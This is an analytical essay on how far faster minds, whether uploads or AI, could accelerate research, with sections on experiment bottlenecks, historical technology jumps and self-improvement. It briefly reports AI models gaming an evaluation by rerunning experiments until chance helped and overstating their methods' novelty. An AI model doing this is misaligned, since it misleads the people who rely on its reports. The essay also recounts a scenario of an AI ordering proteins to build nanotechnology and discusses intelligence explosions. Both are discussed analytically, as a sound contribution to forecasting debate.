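Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* set rank 30 as a challenge for AI, in the hope that a solution would require "a useful new idea". In August 2026, Alpöge and Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank 30 and then 31 within a few days. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* describes their prompt as relatively simple. Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li have since reached 32. Quanta reported in November that these searches had used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. The record had taken 18 years to rise from 28 to 29. Two years later it rose three times in a few months, without the new idea that Epoch AI had hoped for.

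Readers can also check the result without trusting the searcher. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) prints the curve's equation and 32 points, and a computer can confirm in moments that the points lie on the curve and are independent.

### Research without an answer key

Models have done worse when they had to invent a method and judge for themselves whether it was any good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to develop a new way of training language models. A recent paper by human researchers had introduced a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and neither AI model had seen it. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access. The test measured how much of the human technique's improvement they could match with an idea of their own.

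GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of it, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and both described their methods as more novel than they were.

A lack of ideas may not have been the models' only problem, because they also had trouble making an idea work when it was available. Newer models that had evidently memorised the human paper still fell short of its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique, got several bad results and gave up.

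*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with judgement. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing for experiments. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, and rejected both, although the agents had done all the engineering without help.

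One submission scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest score on any criterion. The agents had proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, another small case of multiple discovery, but abandoned them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

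Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The project's leaders acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

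Subject alone doesn't explain the contrast with mathematics, because a model can have new ideas about AI training when it gets quick and reliable feedback on them. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, several models tried to train an image classifier to a set accuracy in as little time as possible. This is AI research too, but the clock gives an immediate and objective score. Fable added new ideas to the best existing program, while two earlier models made mostly shallow changes, such as cutting the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

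### What carries over to an upload

None of the systems that produced these results is limited to human ability. They know more mathematics than any mathematician, and their operators can run them on thousands of problems and publish the 9% that work. An upload would have one person's education and would have to choose its problems carefully. The Unique Games proof is therefore little evidence of what an uploaded complexity theorist could do. If anything, Moshkovitz's reaction suggests that people in her field would not have written the proof even with more time.

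HAWK is more relevant, because specialists already knew all the tools. An uploaded cryptographer running at five times human speed could put in as many hours in a year as a small review group, and would not have to persuade a colleague that an unpromising idea deserved another week. I think an upload would mostly discover results like this, which the field could have had earlier if more people had looked. A larger team of specialists could also find them, though the upload would find them sooner.

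The failures apply less well to an upload. An experienced engineer usually knows when a test was too small to settle anything, and an upload would have the same judgement, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents lacked. An upload might therefore do better than today's models on open-ended research but much worse on problems where it helps to have read a vast amount and to make quick guesses.

Most engineering lies somewhere between the two. A computer can check the arithmetic of a motor design, but engineers have to run the motor on a test rig to find out whether the bearings survive.

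## How far experiments, computing and production hold a fast mind back

An upload running at five times human speed would wait thirty weeks by its own clock for the result of a six-week endurance trial. At a hundred times, it would wait more than eleven years.

Kevin Kelly's best-known argument against sudden leaps is based on the time experiments take. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on The Technium, he attacks "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could find out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because they don't contain enough data. That requires experiments, which take days, months or years on living things because a cell's metabolism can't be hurried. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he adds, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell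 can run faster than a real one, but biologists still have to check the simulation against real cells.

Kelly had smarter-than-human AI in mind, so his argument should apply at least as well to an upload of an ordinary engineer. He expects such an AI to speed up science, perhaps significantly, and to ask questions that no human would. But he rejects the idea that a flood of discoveries would follow within a day or a year. He suspects that thinking is only a small part of science, but he doesn't put a number on it, and the answer depends heavily on that number.

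### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program saves only the time that part takes. The same reasoning applies to projects. If a share p of a project's time is thought, and thought becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The rest of the time, 1 − p, is waiting time: experiments, computer runs, manufacture and approval.

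| Share of the project that is thought | Thought 5 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

A little waiting does little harm to an upload running at five times human speed, which is roughly the ceiling for a detailed one on ordinary chips. It still finishes a project that is 90% thought and 10% waiting 3.6 times faster than a human would. At a thousand times human speed, the same waiting takes up nearly all the remaining time, so the upload finishes only about 10 times faster.

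The law predicts when a single project will finish if thinking and waiting alternate. In practice they overlap. While the bearings are being tested, the upload can redesign the housing or start on another motor. A firm with enough projects could keep a fast upload busy all the time, so the firm would get many more designs a year even though each one still took months to test.

The share of research time spent thinking varies widely between fields. In pure mathematics it is close to 100%. Yudkowsky puts astronomy and particle physics at the other extreme, noting that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists did not find it until 2012, using the Large Hadron Collider. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had approved the collider in 1994 and switched it on in 2008. Faster theorists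 could have brought the prediction forward by a few months or years. Faster engineers might have saved more time, because some of the fourteen years of construction went into designing magnets and detectors.

### The timetable of an AI-found drug

Drug development is close to Kelly's own examples, and the programme for one drug, rentosertib, now has dates for almost every stage. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to block and the molecule that blocks it. *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* (Springer Nature Communities) gives the dates up to 2024. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had been treated in the final trial, and *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) gives the company's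 plan for the rest.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the protein and the molecule | 2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Animal tests and first safety trials | to April 2023 | 26 |
| Trial on 71 patients, treated for 12 weeks | to August 2024 | 16 |
| Gap before the final trial | to September 2026 | 25 |
| Enrolling 320 patients in the final trial | to November 2028 | 26 |
| Treating the last of them for 52 weeks, first results | to December 2029 | 13 |
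| Application and approval, if the drug works | to September 2030 | 9 |

Insilico's whole programme should take 133 months, and AI mainly shortened the first stage, which took 18. The industry usually takes two and a half to four years to reach that point, according to Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, which Insilico's own scientists wrote. So AI saved one to two and a half years, and approval should come after 11 years when it might otherwise have taken 12 to 14. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the first stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if that stage had taken no time, the programme would still last 115 months.

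Biology accounts for less of the delay than Kelly's argument suggests. One patient trial treats each person for 12 weeks and the other for 52, a total of about 15 of the 115 months. Much of the rest is spent finding patients, preparing trials and getting permission. A fast upload could write the application to the regulator in days. The company expects to need about 50 hospitals and clinics to fill the final trial. With a hundred, it might fill the places in half the time, but that would require more money and doctors, which faster thinking would not provide.

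Nobody can skip the final trial, because its outcome is unknown. In the 12-week trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the groups had only 18 and 17 people, and the margins of error overlapped.

### Whether the waiting can shrink

Yudkowsky anticipated most of these objections in 2013. His replies all suggest that waiting time would shrink once minds were so fast that waiting was the main problem.

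He argues that if a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, their brains must be limiting its progress more than its instruments are, and researchers who never slept would speed it up. In astronomy and particle physics, by contrast, every minute of machine time is booked. He concludes that most fields are limited by thought.

That is good evidence for a modest speedup but not for a large one. An instrument used 40 hours a week could run for at most 168, or 4.2 times as long. An upload that worked at five times human speed, and used the instrument for the same share of its work as a human researcher, would need 200 hours a week and therefore a second instrument. Some experiments also continue after everyone has gone home, such as those that wait for cells to grow or a furnace to cool.

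The second reply is that if thought became fast and instruments became the obstacle, investment would move to the instruments. People can't buy faster brains today, so they have had little reason to buy instruments that outpace the brains they have. The covid vaccines show how well paying to speed up the slow stages can work. Moderna and its government partners settled on the design of their vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Vaccines had usually taken about ten years. Designing it a thousand times faster would have saved two days, while governments saved years by paying for the stages to overlap and for factories to start before the trials had finished. The rapid spread of the virus also helped, because the trials could count enough infections within months. Production still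 took time, and Moderna shipped most of its first 800 million or so doses in 2021.

*Think Twice* (2013), a point-by-point reply to Kelly, makes a similar case from the Second World War. It attributes radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers to those six years, and offers a guess that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war. The list overstates wartime progress, since British engineers had demonstrated radar in 1935 and the first jet aircraft flew days before the war began. Even so, a three- to fourfold speedup would be large, given that people were thinking no faster than before.

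Yudkowsky concedes that building better instruments takes much longer than writing better software, so the new balance might still be slow. He compares the delay to the one in the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred emerged late, but those few made the reaction double every two minutes instead of every fraction of a second. A small share of slow steps can limit the speed of the whole process, as in Amdahl's law.

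The third reply is that scientists have learned only a fraction of what they could from their existing data. In 1986, for example, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that papers on fish oil reported that it made blood flow more easily, and that papers on Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, reported that patients' blood was unusually thick. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. He found the idea by reading, as Yudkowsky would expect, but doctors had to give people fish oil to find out whether it worked.

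*Think Twice* argues that people can reach correct conclusions from surprisingly little information. It describes a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, but they had presumably seen pictures of him before. An engineer with years of experience may likewise diagnose a fault from one strange noise, but data on a new alloy can't show how it behaves at temperatures nobody has tried.

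### Choosing experiments well

In his last reply, Yudkowsky returns to his fast civilisation in a box, which he says would learn as much as it could from each observation and plan its few actions very carefully to gain faster ways of acting. Choosing its own actions matters because a researcher who chooses the next question can learn much faster than one who only has answers to other people's questions.

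The aircraft motor shows how much time planning can save. Suppose the engineers need to know the highest speed at which the bearings survive a six-week trial, and the limit could lie in any of 1,024 speed bands. Raising the speed one band at a time could take 1,023 trials, or 118 years. A sensible engineer would test the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half contains the limit, and so on. With more rigs, each round of tests can divide the range into more pieces.

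| Test rigs | Rounds | Trials in total | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60 weeks |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 30 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 12 weeks |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 6 weeks |

*Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand, and the method in the top row achieves about that ratio. But any competent engineer already knows the method, so using it gives an upload no advantage over its human colleagues. An upload might gain one by thinking harder before testing. If calculation could narrow the range from 1,024 bands to 32, a single rig would need five rounds instead of ten. To get below six weeks, the engineers would have to make bearings wear out sooner, for example with heavier loads, and they couldn't trust the result without knowing how wear depends on load.

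A fast mind could run more experiments by using automated ("self-driving") laboratories, where software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. In 2023, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixed powders, baked them and X-rayed the products for 17 days, and its makers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was a new material. The experiments had become easier to run than to interpret, a problem that better thinking could fix.

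In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and cut the cost of producing a test protein by 40%. The campaign took six rounds, with thousands of mixtures tested at once in each, as in the bottom row of the table. This works well when each experiment fits into a tiny well on a plastic plate, but nobody can test thousands of aircraft motors that way.

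### The protein-folding forecast

Yudkowsky's most specific answer to the problem of slow experiments concerns proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For about fifty years, biologists could not reliably predict the shape from the amino acid sequence. In 2013, Yudkowsky argued that if pure thought could solve this problem, molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) would probably follow very soon.

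In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI that can predict protein structures emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build improved ribosomes, the structures that make proteins in cells, and uses those to build more advanced machinery, including much faster processors. In The Technium, Kelly quotes a similar scenario, in which the proteins arrive by FedEx in two days, as an example of what he doesn't believe. Yudkowsky jokes that the AI might complain of waiting twenty thousand years for its delivery. For a three-day wait to seem that long, the AI would have to think roughly 2.4 million times as fast as a person.

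The first part of the forecast has largely come true. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures in a blind contest, most of them nearly as accurately as laboratory measurements. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3 extended the method in 2024 to proteins joined to DNA, RNA and small molecules. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared that year's Nobel Prize in chemistry with David Baker, who was honored for designing proteins that don't exist in nature. Six years after AlphaFold 2, biologists use these tools every day, but nobody has built the molecular factories in Yudkowsky's scenario.

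This is only a partial test, because he was imagining a superintelligence that would know how to use the answer. AlphaFold also solved a narrower problem than the scenario requires. It predicts the shape that a given sequence folds into, whereas someone building a molecular machine has to find sequences whose products will move, fit together and keep working. Baker's methods have made progress on this, but researchers still have to test in the laboratory whether the designs work.

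AlphaFold also depended on experiments, because it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out in the lab over half a century. Yudkowsky could fairly point out that the answer was already in those data and nobody had been able to extract it. Kelly could reply that collecting the data took decades of experiments.

The test is fairer for an upload than for a superintelligence. Thousands of capable human scientists have had protein structures on demand for years without turning them into nanotechnology. One more mind of the same quality, even running five times as fast, would probably not have done so either.

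### Waiting for computers

A fast mind would also have to wait for its computers. At a million times human speed, a one-second program would take 11.6 days of the mind's time, and a thirty-second program would take most of a year. A processor that performs three billion steps a second would seem to perform three thousand. The mind would have to do much of its arithmetic itself, as engineers did before computers, and would think carefully before running any program.

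No upload is likely to come near that speed, but waiting for ordinary engineering software could be a nuisance even at much lower speeds. An engineer who starts a ten-hour airflow simulation in the evening has the answer the next morning. An upload running at five times human speed would experience the same wait as about two days, and one running at a hundred times as about six weeks. Faster chips wouldn't necessarily help, because the upload is also a program. If both the upload and the simulation moved to chips twice as fast, the simulation would finish in five hours, but the wait would feel just as long to the upload.

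Adding chips speeds up a simulation of air or metal only up to a point. The simulation advances in small time steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra chips shorten each step but don't reduce the number of steps. An upload could use the wait to look for a better method, and a good method can make a program many times faster.

Simulation is the main way to replace an experiment with a calculation, but the computing it needs can rise steeply. With the method chemists usually treat as their standard of accuracy for small molecules, doubling the number of atoms takes about 128 times as much computing. Methods that need less computing can handle larger molecules, but chemists then have to check the results in a laboratory.

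### Writing code and releasing it

Software can be developed without factories or clinical trials, so faster work should increase output most directly there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools recorded 180% more code changes than they otherwise would have. They worked on 50% more projects but released only 30% more finished versions.

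Part of that gap comes from how people write code with AI, which is known to write more lines than a person would. Agents working alongside a developer raised the number of lines changed by 741%. Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they enter a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested for this using Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting rise of 23% in code changes among its adopters, compared with 109% for the AI agents. The figure for releases excludes agents that work on their own, because they can't publish releases. Without those agents, code changes rose by 140%, or 2.4-fold. If coding became 2.4 times as fast but releases rose only 1.3-fold, then by Amdahl's law AI would have sped up only about 40% of the work.

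The economists' own model implies smaller gains than Amdahl's law. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort that later stages need. If 1% more code would normally raise the next stage's output by half a percent, their formula implies that unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, whereas Amdahl's law, with half the work sped up, would allow it to double. The formula gives a smaller gain because it keeps human effort at the later stage fixed, while under Amdahl's law people can spend the time they save on the stages that are still slow.

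Those later stages are mostly reviewing code, testing it and deciding what to release. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer thinks people still do some of these tasks because AI is bad at them. The tasks are slow because a person has to think, so an upload of a good software engineer could do them at five times the speed too. The study measures what happens when AI speeds up only some of the thinking, so an upload should lose less of its advantage before a release.

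An upload would still need people to use what it made. In four large app stores, the number of new apps has risen since 2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people are slow to find and adopt new ones. If people are slow, an upload could release an improved version every day and still wait weeks to learn whether anyone preferred it.

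## How often technology has jumped ahead of its trend, and why

Human engineers have sometimes made sudden advances. In 1945, the energy that a kilogram of explosive could release rose more than two thousandfold in one step. The history of such jumps gives a rough idea of how often to expect one and whether faster thought would have produced more.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrived at once. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If an invention takes it to 800, it has gained 100 years' worth of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts ignores jumps under ten years and calls those of a hundred or more large. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher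 judges that it clearly departs from an established trend, because a line through a few scattered points doesn't reliably predict what comes next.

By this standard, doubling the aircraft motor's power per kilogram after seven years would not count, because the new motor would be only seven years ahead of the industry's 5% trend. A large jump would need a motor about 130 times as good as its best rival. Where progress has been slow, a much smaller improvement is enough. In 1876, Rouen Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then in existence by about four metres. That counts as a jump of more than 300 years, though not a robust one.

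For explosives, the usual measure is how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of the explosive.

| Explosive | Date | Kilograms of TNT to match one kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | About 800 | 0.5 |
| Hexanitrobenzene | 1942 | 1.85 |
| "Fat Man", the Nagasaki bomb | 1945 | About 4,500 |

Between the first two rows, the figure grew by a factor of 3.7 in 1,142 years. Using natural logarithms, the yearly growth rate was

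ln(1.85 / 0.5) / 1,142 = 0.00115, or about 0.11%.

At that rate, getting from 1.85 to 4,500 would have taken

ln(4,500 / 1.85) / 0.00115 = about 6,800 years.

The jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons took three years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it at about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. That number depends heavily on the assumed trend, though no plausible trend makes it small. Leaving out gunpowder reduces it to somewhat over three thousand years, while a straight line through the first two rows of data raises it to 3.8 million.

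The same bomb was no clear advance in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, building one more bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb.

### What the search found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. The researchers started from around ninety suggestions, some from the public. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, they offered $50 to $500 for a strong example. They found 63 events that produced 88 jumps of at least ten years ahead of the trend. Ten of those events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

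| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,100 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 350 |
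| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | 6,800 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps are less certain than the label "robust" implies. The record-holder before the Pyramid of Djoser is about 1,350 years older, and taller structures built in between may have left no trace. The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* is based on the assumption that ships had been growing steadily. Warships of the time were growing faster and faster, and measured against a curve that allows for this, the jump is 11 to 13 years.

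An invention can matter a great deal without causing a jump in the obvious measure, and several famous ones are missing from the list. The researchers found no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived, and no jump in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

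### How much the search inflates the rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large, robust jump. These jumps averaged about one per trend per thousand years. AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound, because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere (2020) tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had shown a big jump, and guessed that about a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves four of the 50, or 8%. This is a quick estimate, based mostly on reading each technology's Wikipedia entry.

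Researchers who collected trends for other purposes have found mostly steady progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the earlier cost trends of 53 technologies to forecast later costs that were already known. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) reports that 73 measures of performance in 28 fields, including electric motors, generally improved by a steady percentage each year.

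A steady trend can eventually produce a change about as large as a sudden jump. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of a watt of solar capacity fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. That is almost the same factor by which Fat Man outperformed the best chemical explosive, but the price drop took 57 years.

Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, go further and conclude that nobody has shown a statistically reliable jump in performance. They argue that progress in a fast-moving field can look sudden when years of data are missing. This is a fair objection to the older records, but missing data can't explain the jump to the atomic bomb, because no chemical explosive comes close to filling the gap between 1.85 and 4,500.

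The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, while all other measures averaged 0.7. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. If so, an upload working on motors would be unlikely to produce a jump in power per kilogram, since motor makers already compete on it.

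### What caused the jumps

Nuclear weapons depended on a new physical principle. Chemical explosives rearrange the electrons around atoms, while a nuclear bomb splits the nuclei, which hold far more energy. According to figures in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015), a kilogram of uranium holds about 17 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Fat Man achieved only about a four-thousandth of that ratio, and most of its weight was not nuclear fuel.

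Grace adds that a feeble first bomb was hardly possible, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A commenter on her essay disagreed, saying that a bomb made with impure plutonium fizzles and that the United States later built a warhead equal to only 10 tons of TNT. That warhead would still have been a large jump, because it was light enough to be hundreds of times as powerful as its own weight in TNT, but a bomb as heavy as Fat Man that fizzled at 10 tons would not have been.

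The superconductor jump followed a surprise in basic physics. Superconductors carry current without resistance, but only when very cold. Physicists thought theory ruled them out above about 30 kelvin, or 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, though few people had thought ceramics worth trying. Other groups tried similar ceramics and passed 90 kelvin within a year. Thinking faster would not have helped anyone who trusted the theory and so did not test ceramics.

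The speed of Atlantic crossings jumped when steadily improving aircraft passed a threshold in range. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, their plane was already about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Missiles had an even sharper threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, which is at least 24 times the previous record for a crossing. Grace points out that anyone watching the range of aircraft or rockets could have predicted these jumps. Faster engineers would have made the jumps happen sooner, but not made them much larger.

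Other jumps came from a decision to build something unusually big. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air, but it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Armies could perhaps have built such a gun years earlier if they had wanted one. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years because there was too little cargo to fill it.

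The *Great Eastern* also shows what one determined person can do, since it seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted it. The businessman Cyrus Field likewise kept the transatlantic telegraph project going through five attempts in nine years. The 1858 cable failed after about a month, and the next working cable took eight years, mostly because Field had trouble raising money. In his working notes, *Added techprior database* (2020), Sempere credits the jump in aviation to the Wright brothers, whom he considers more analytical and capable than earlier pioneers.

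The George Washington Bridge may be the best evidence that an uploaded engineer could make a technological leap. Its span was nearly twice the previous world record, and its deck was far thinner for its length than those of other long bridges. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, relied on a still unconfirmed theory that the weight of a long deck would help to keep it steady. Better calculation, which a fast mind could supply, made the bolder design possible. But New York also had an unusually valuable stretch of water to bridge and the money to do it.

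### What faster thought would have done for the bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. It cost about $26 billion in 2014 prices, of which about 90% went on building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium. The bomb was thousands of times as powerful as TNT because of the physics, not because of the size of the team or any one insight, though people could change when it was built.

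| Stage | Dates | Months | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the discovery of fission to a promising estimate | December 1938 to March 1940 | 15 | Mostly thought, with some measurement |
| To a full-scale project | to August 1942 | 29 | Measurement and persuading governments |
| To the first test | to July 1945 | 35 | Factories, production and bomb design |

Two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, made the estimate that ended the first stage. They calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of the right kind of uranium, where others had assumed tons. The true figure was many times higher, but still small enough for an aircraft to carry. Physicists who thought five times as fast might have reached this result in three months, a year sooner. It is unclear whether governments would have acted on it in the spring of 1939, before the war.

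Faster thought would have saved much less time in the last stage. The designers of the uranium bomb finished its specifications in February 1945, then waited until July for enough uranium. In 1944, physicists discovered that their first design for the plutonium bomb would go off too early, and they needed about a year to develop another. Reactors were producing the plutonium during that year, so a quicker redesign would have meant a longer wait for the metal. Faster engineers could have helped more by designing the factories sooner, though workers would still have had to build them and run them for months.

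The largest delay came earlier, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody tested her idea, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't find the pieces until more than four years later. Fermi's group had the equipment and the time but lacked the willingness to take an unlikely explanation seriously. An upload of someone with Noddack's suspicion and a laboratory might have discovered fission about four years sooner, but so might a colleague who had listened to her.

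### How far the past applies to uploads

A single upload running at five times human speed would hardly change the odds of a jump in a field of 20,000 engineers. If everyone in the field thought five times as fast, and jumps became five times as common, a trend that had one large, robust jump every thousand years would have one every two hundred. Most of the time, people would see a steeper trend rather than a jump.

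However, a jump and a steeper trend often arrive together. Grace counted 15 trends in which the pace of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the discovery of YBCO, compared with 0.41 before. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions, such as the great pyramids, after which nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

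AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies the historical record to AI. It puts the default chance of any particular jump quite low, and finds the arguments that human-level AI would be an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

Humans did all the research behind these figures, and Sempere concedes that his probabilities may hold only while that remains true. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* discusses Yudkowsky's argument that the arrival of human intelligence was itself a break with the past that no record of earlier animals' progress would have predicted. The essay accepts much of his case for fast progress but argues that it supports a fast, continuous rise as well as a sudden one.

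The strength of this reply depends on how many uploads there are and how fast they run. One upload at five times human speed is still the kind of researcher that produced the historical record, so the record is a reasonable guide to what it would do. Ten thousand copies at a hundred times human speed would have no precedent, so a low rate of jumps among human teams is weak evidence about what they would do. The ten large jumps show that people can make one without uploads when physics allows it and someone funds the work.

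Steady progress can also look like a jump to people who haven't been watching it closely. A commenter on Sempere's essay asked whether progress in large ships looked continuous from Tokugawa Japan, which had shut itself off from most foreign trade. European and American shipbuilders had developed the steam warship in many small steps, but most Japanese people had seen none of those steps when American steamships arrived in 1853. A company that improved its uploads in secret could surprise its competitors in the same way, even if its own engineers had seen only steady progress. The first working upload might surprise even those engineers if an emulation is useless until nearly every part of it is right.

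## What happens if uploads improve uploads

An uploaded engineer could work on the program that runs it. If it found a way to halve the memory and arithmetic each upload needs, the 20,000 chips that held one upload would hold two, still at five times human speed. The two could look for the next improvement together, and if they halved the requirements again, the same chips would hold four. The owner could also take part of the gain as speed and run fewer, faster uploads, which lose less to the parallel penalty. If each round of improvement came sooner than the last, the result would be an intelligence explosion.

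Human engineers would have to make the first three to five halvings of the requirements, because they cost less. An hour of the upload's thought costs about $8,000, against $200 for a senior engineer. The requirements must fall about 40-fold before uploads are the cheaper way to improve uploads, or eightfold if working fast spares them the parallel penalty.

### Faster minds and smarter minds

Like Hutter, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity* (2010). In a speed explosion, chip designers run on the chips they design. Suppose chips double in speed after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. The first doubling takes two years. The second takes one, because the designers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, though Chalmers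 accepts that physics would stop the process at some point.

In an intelligence explosion, a machine smarter than any human designs one smarter than itself, which then does the same. Chalmers takes this idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. Either explosion could happen without the other.

Uploads seem better suited to a speed explosion, since they could design chips as well as the people they came from. But the four-year figure assumes that producing faster chips takes only thought. If building a factory and making the chips takes up one of the first two years, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that step, successive doublings take 24, 18, 15 and 13.5 months, and never less than 12. Speed would still double about once a year, which is fast but not an explosion.

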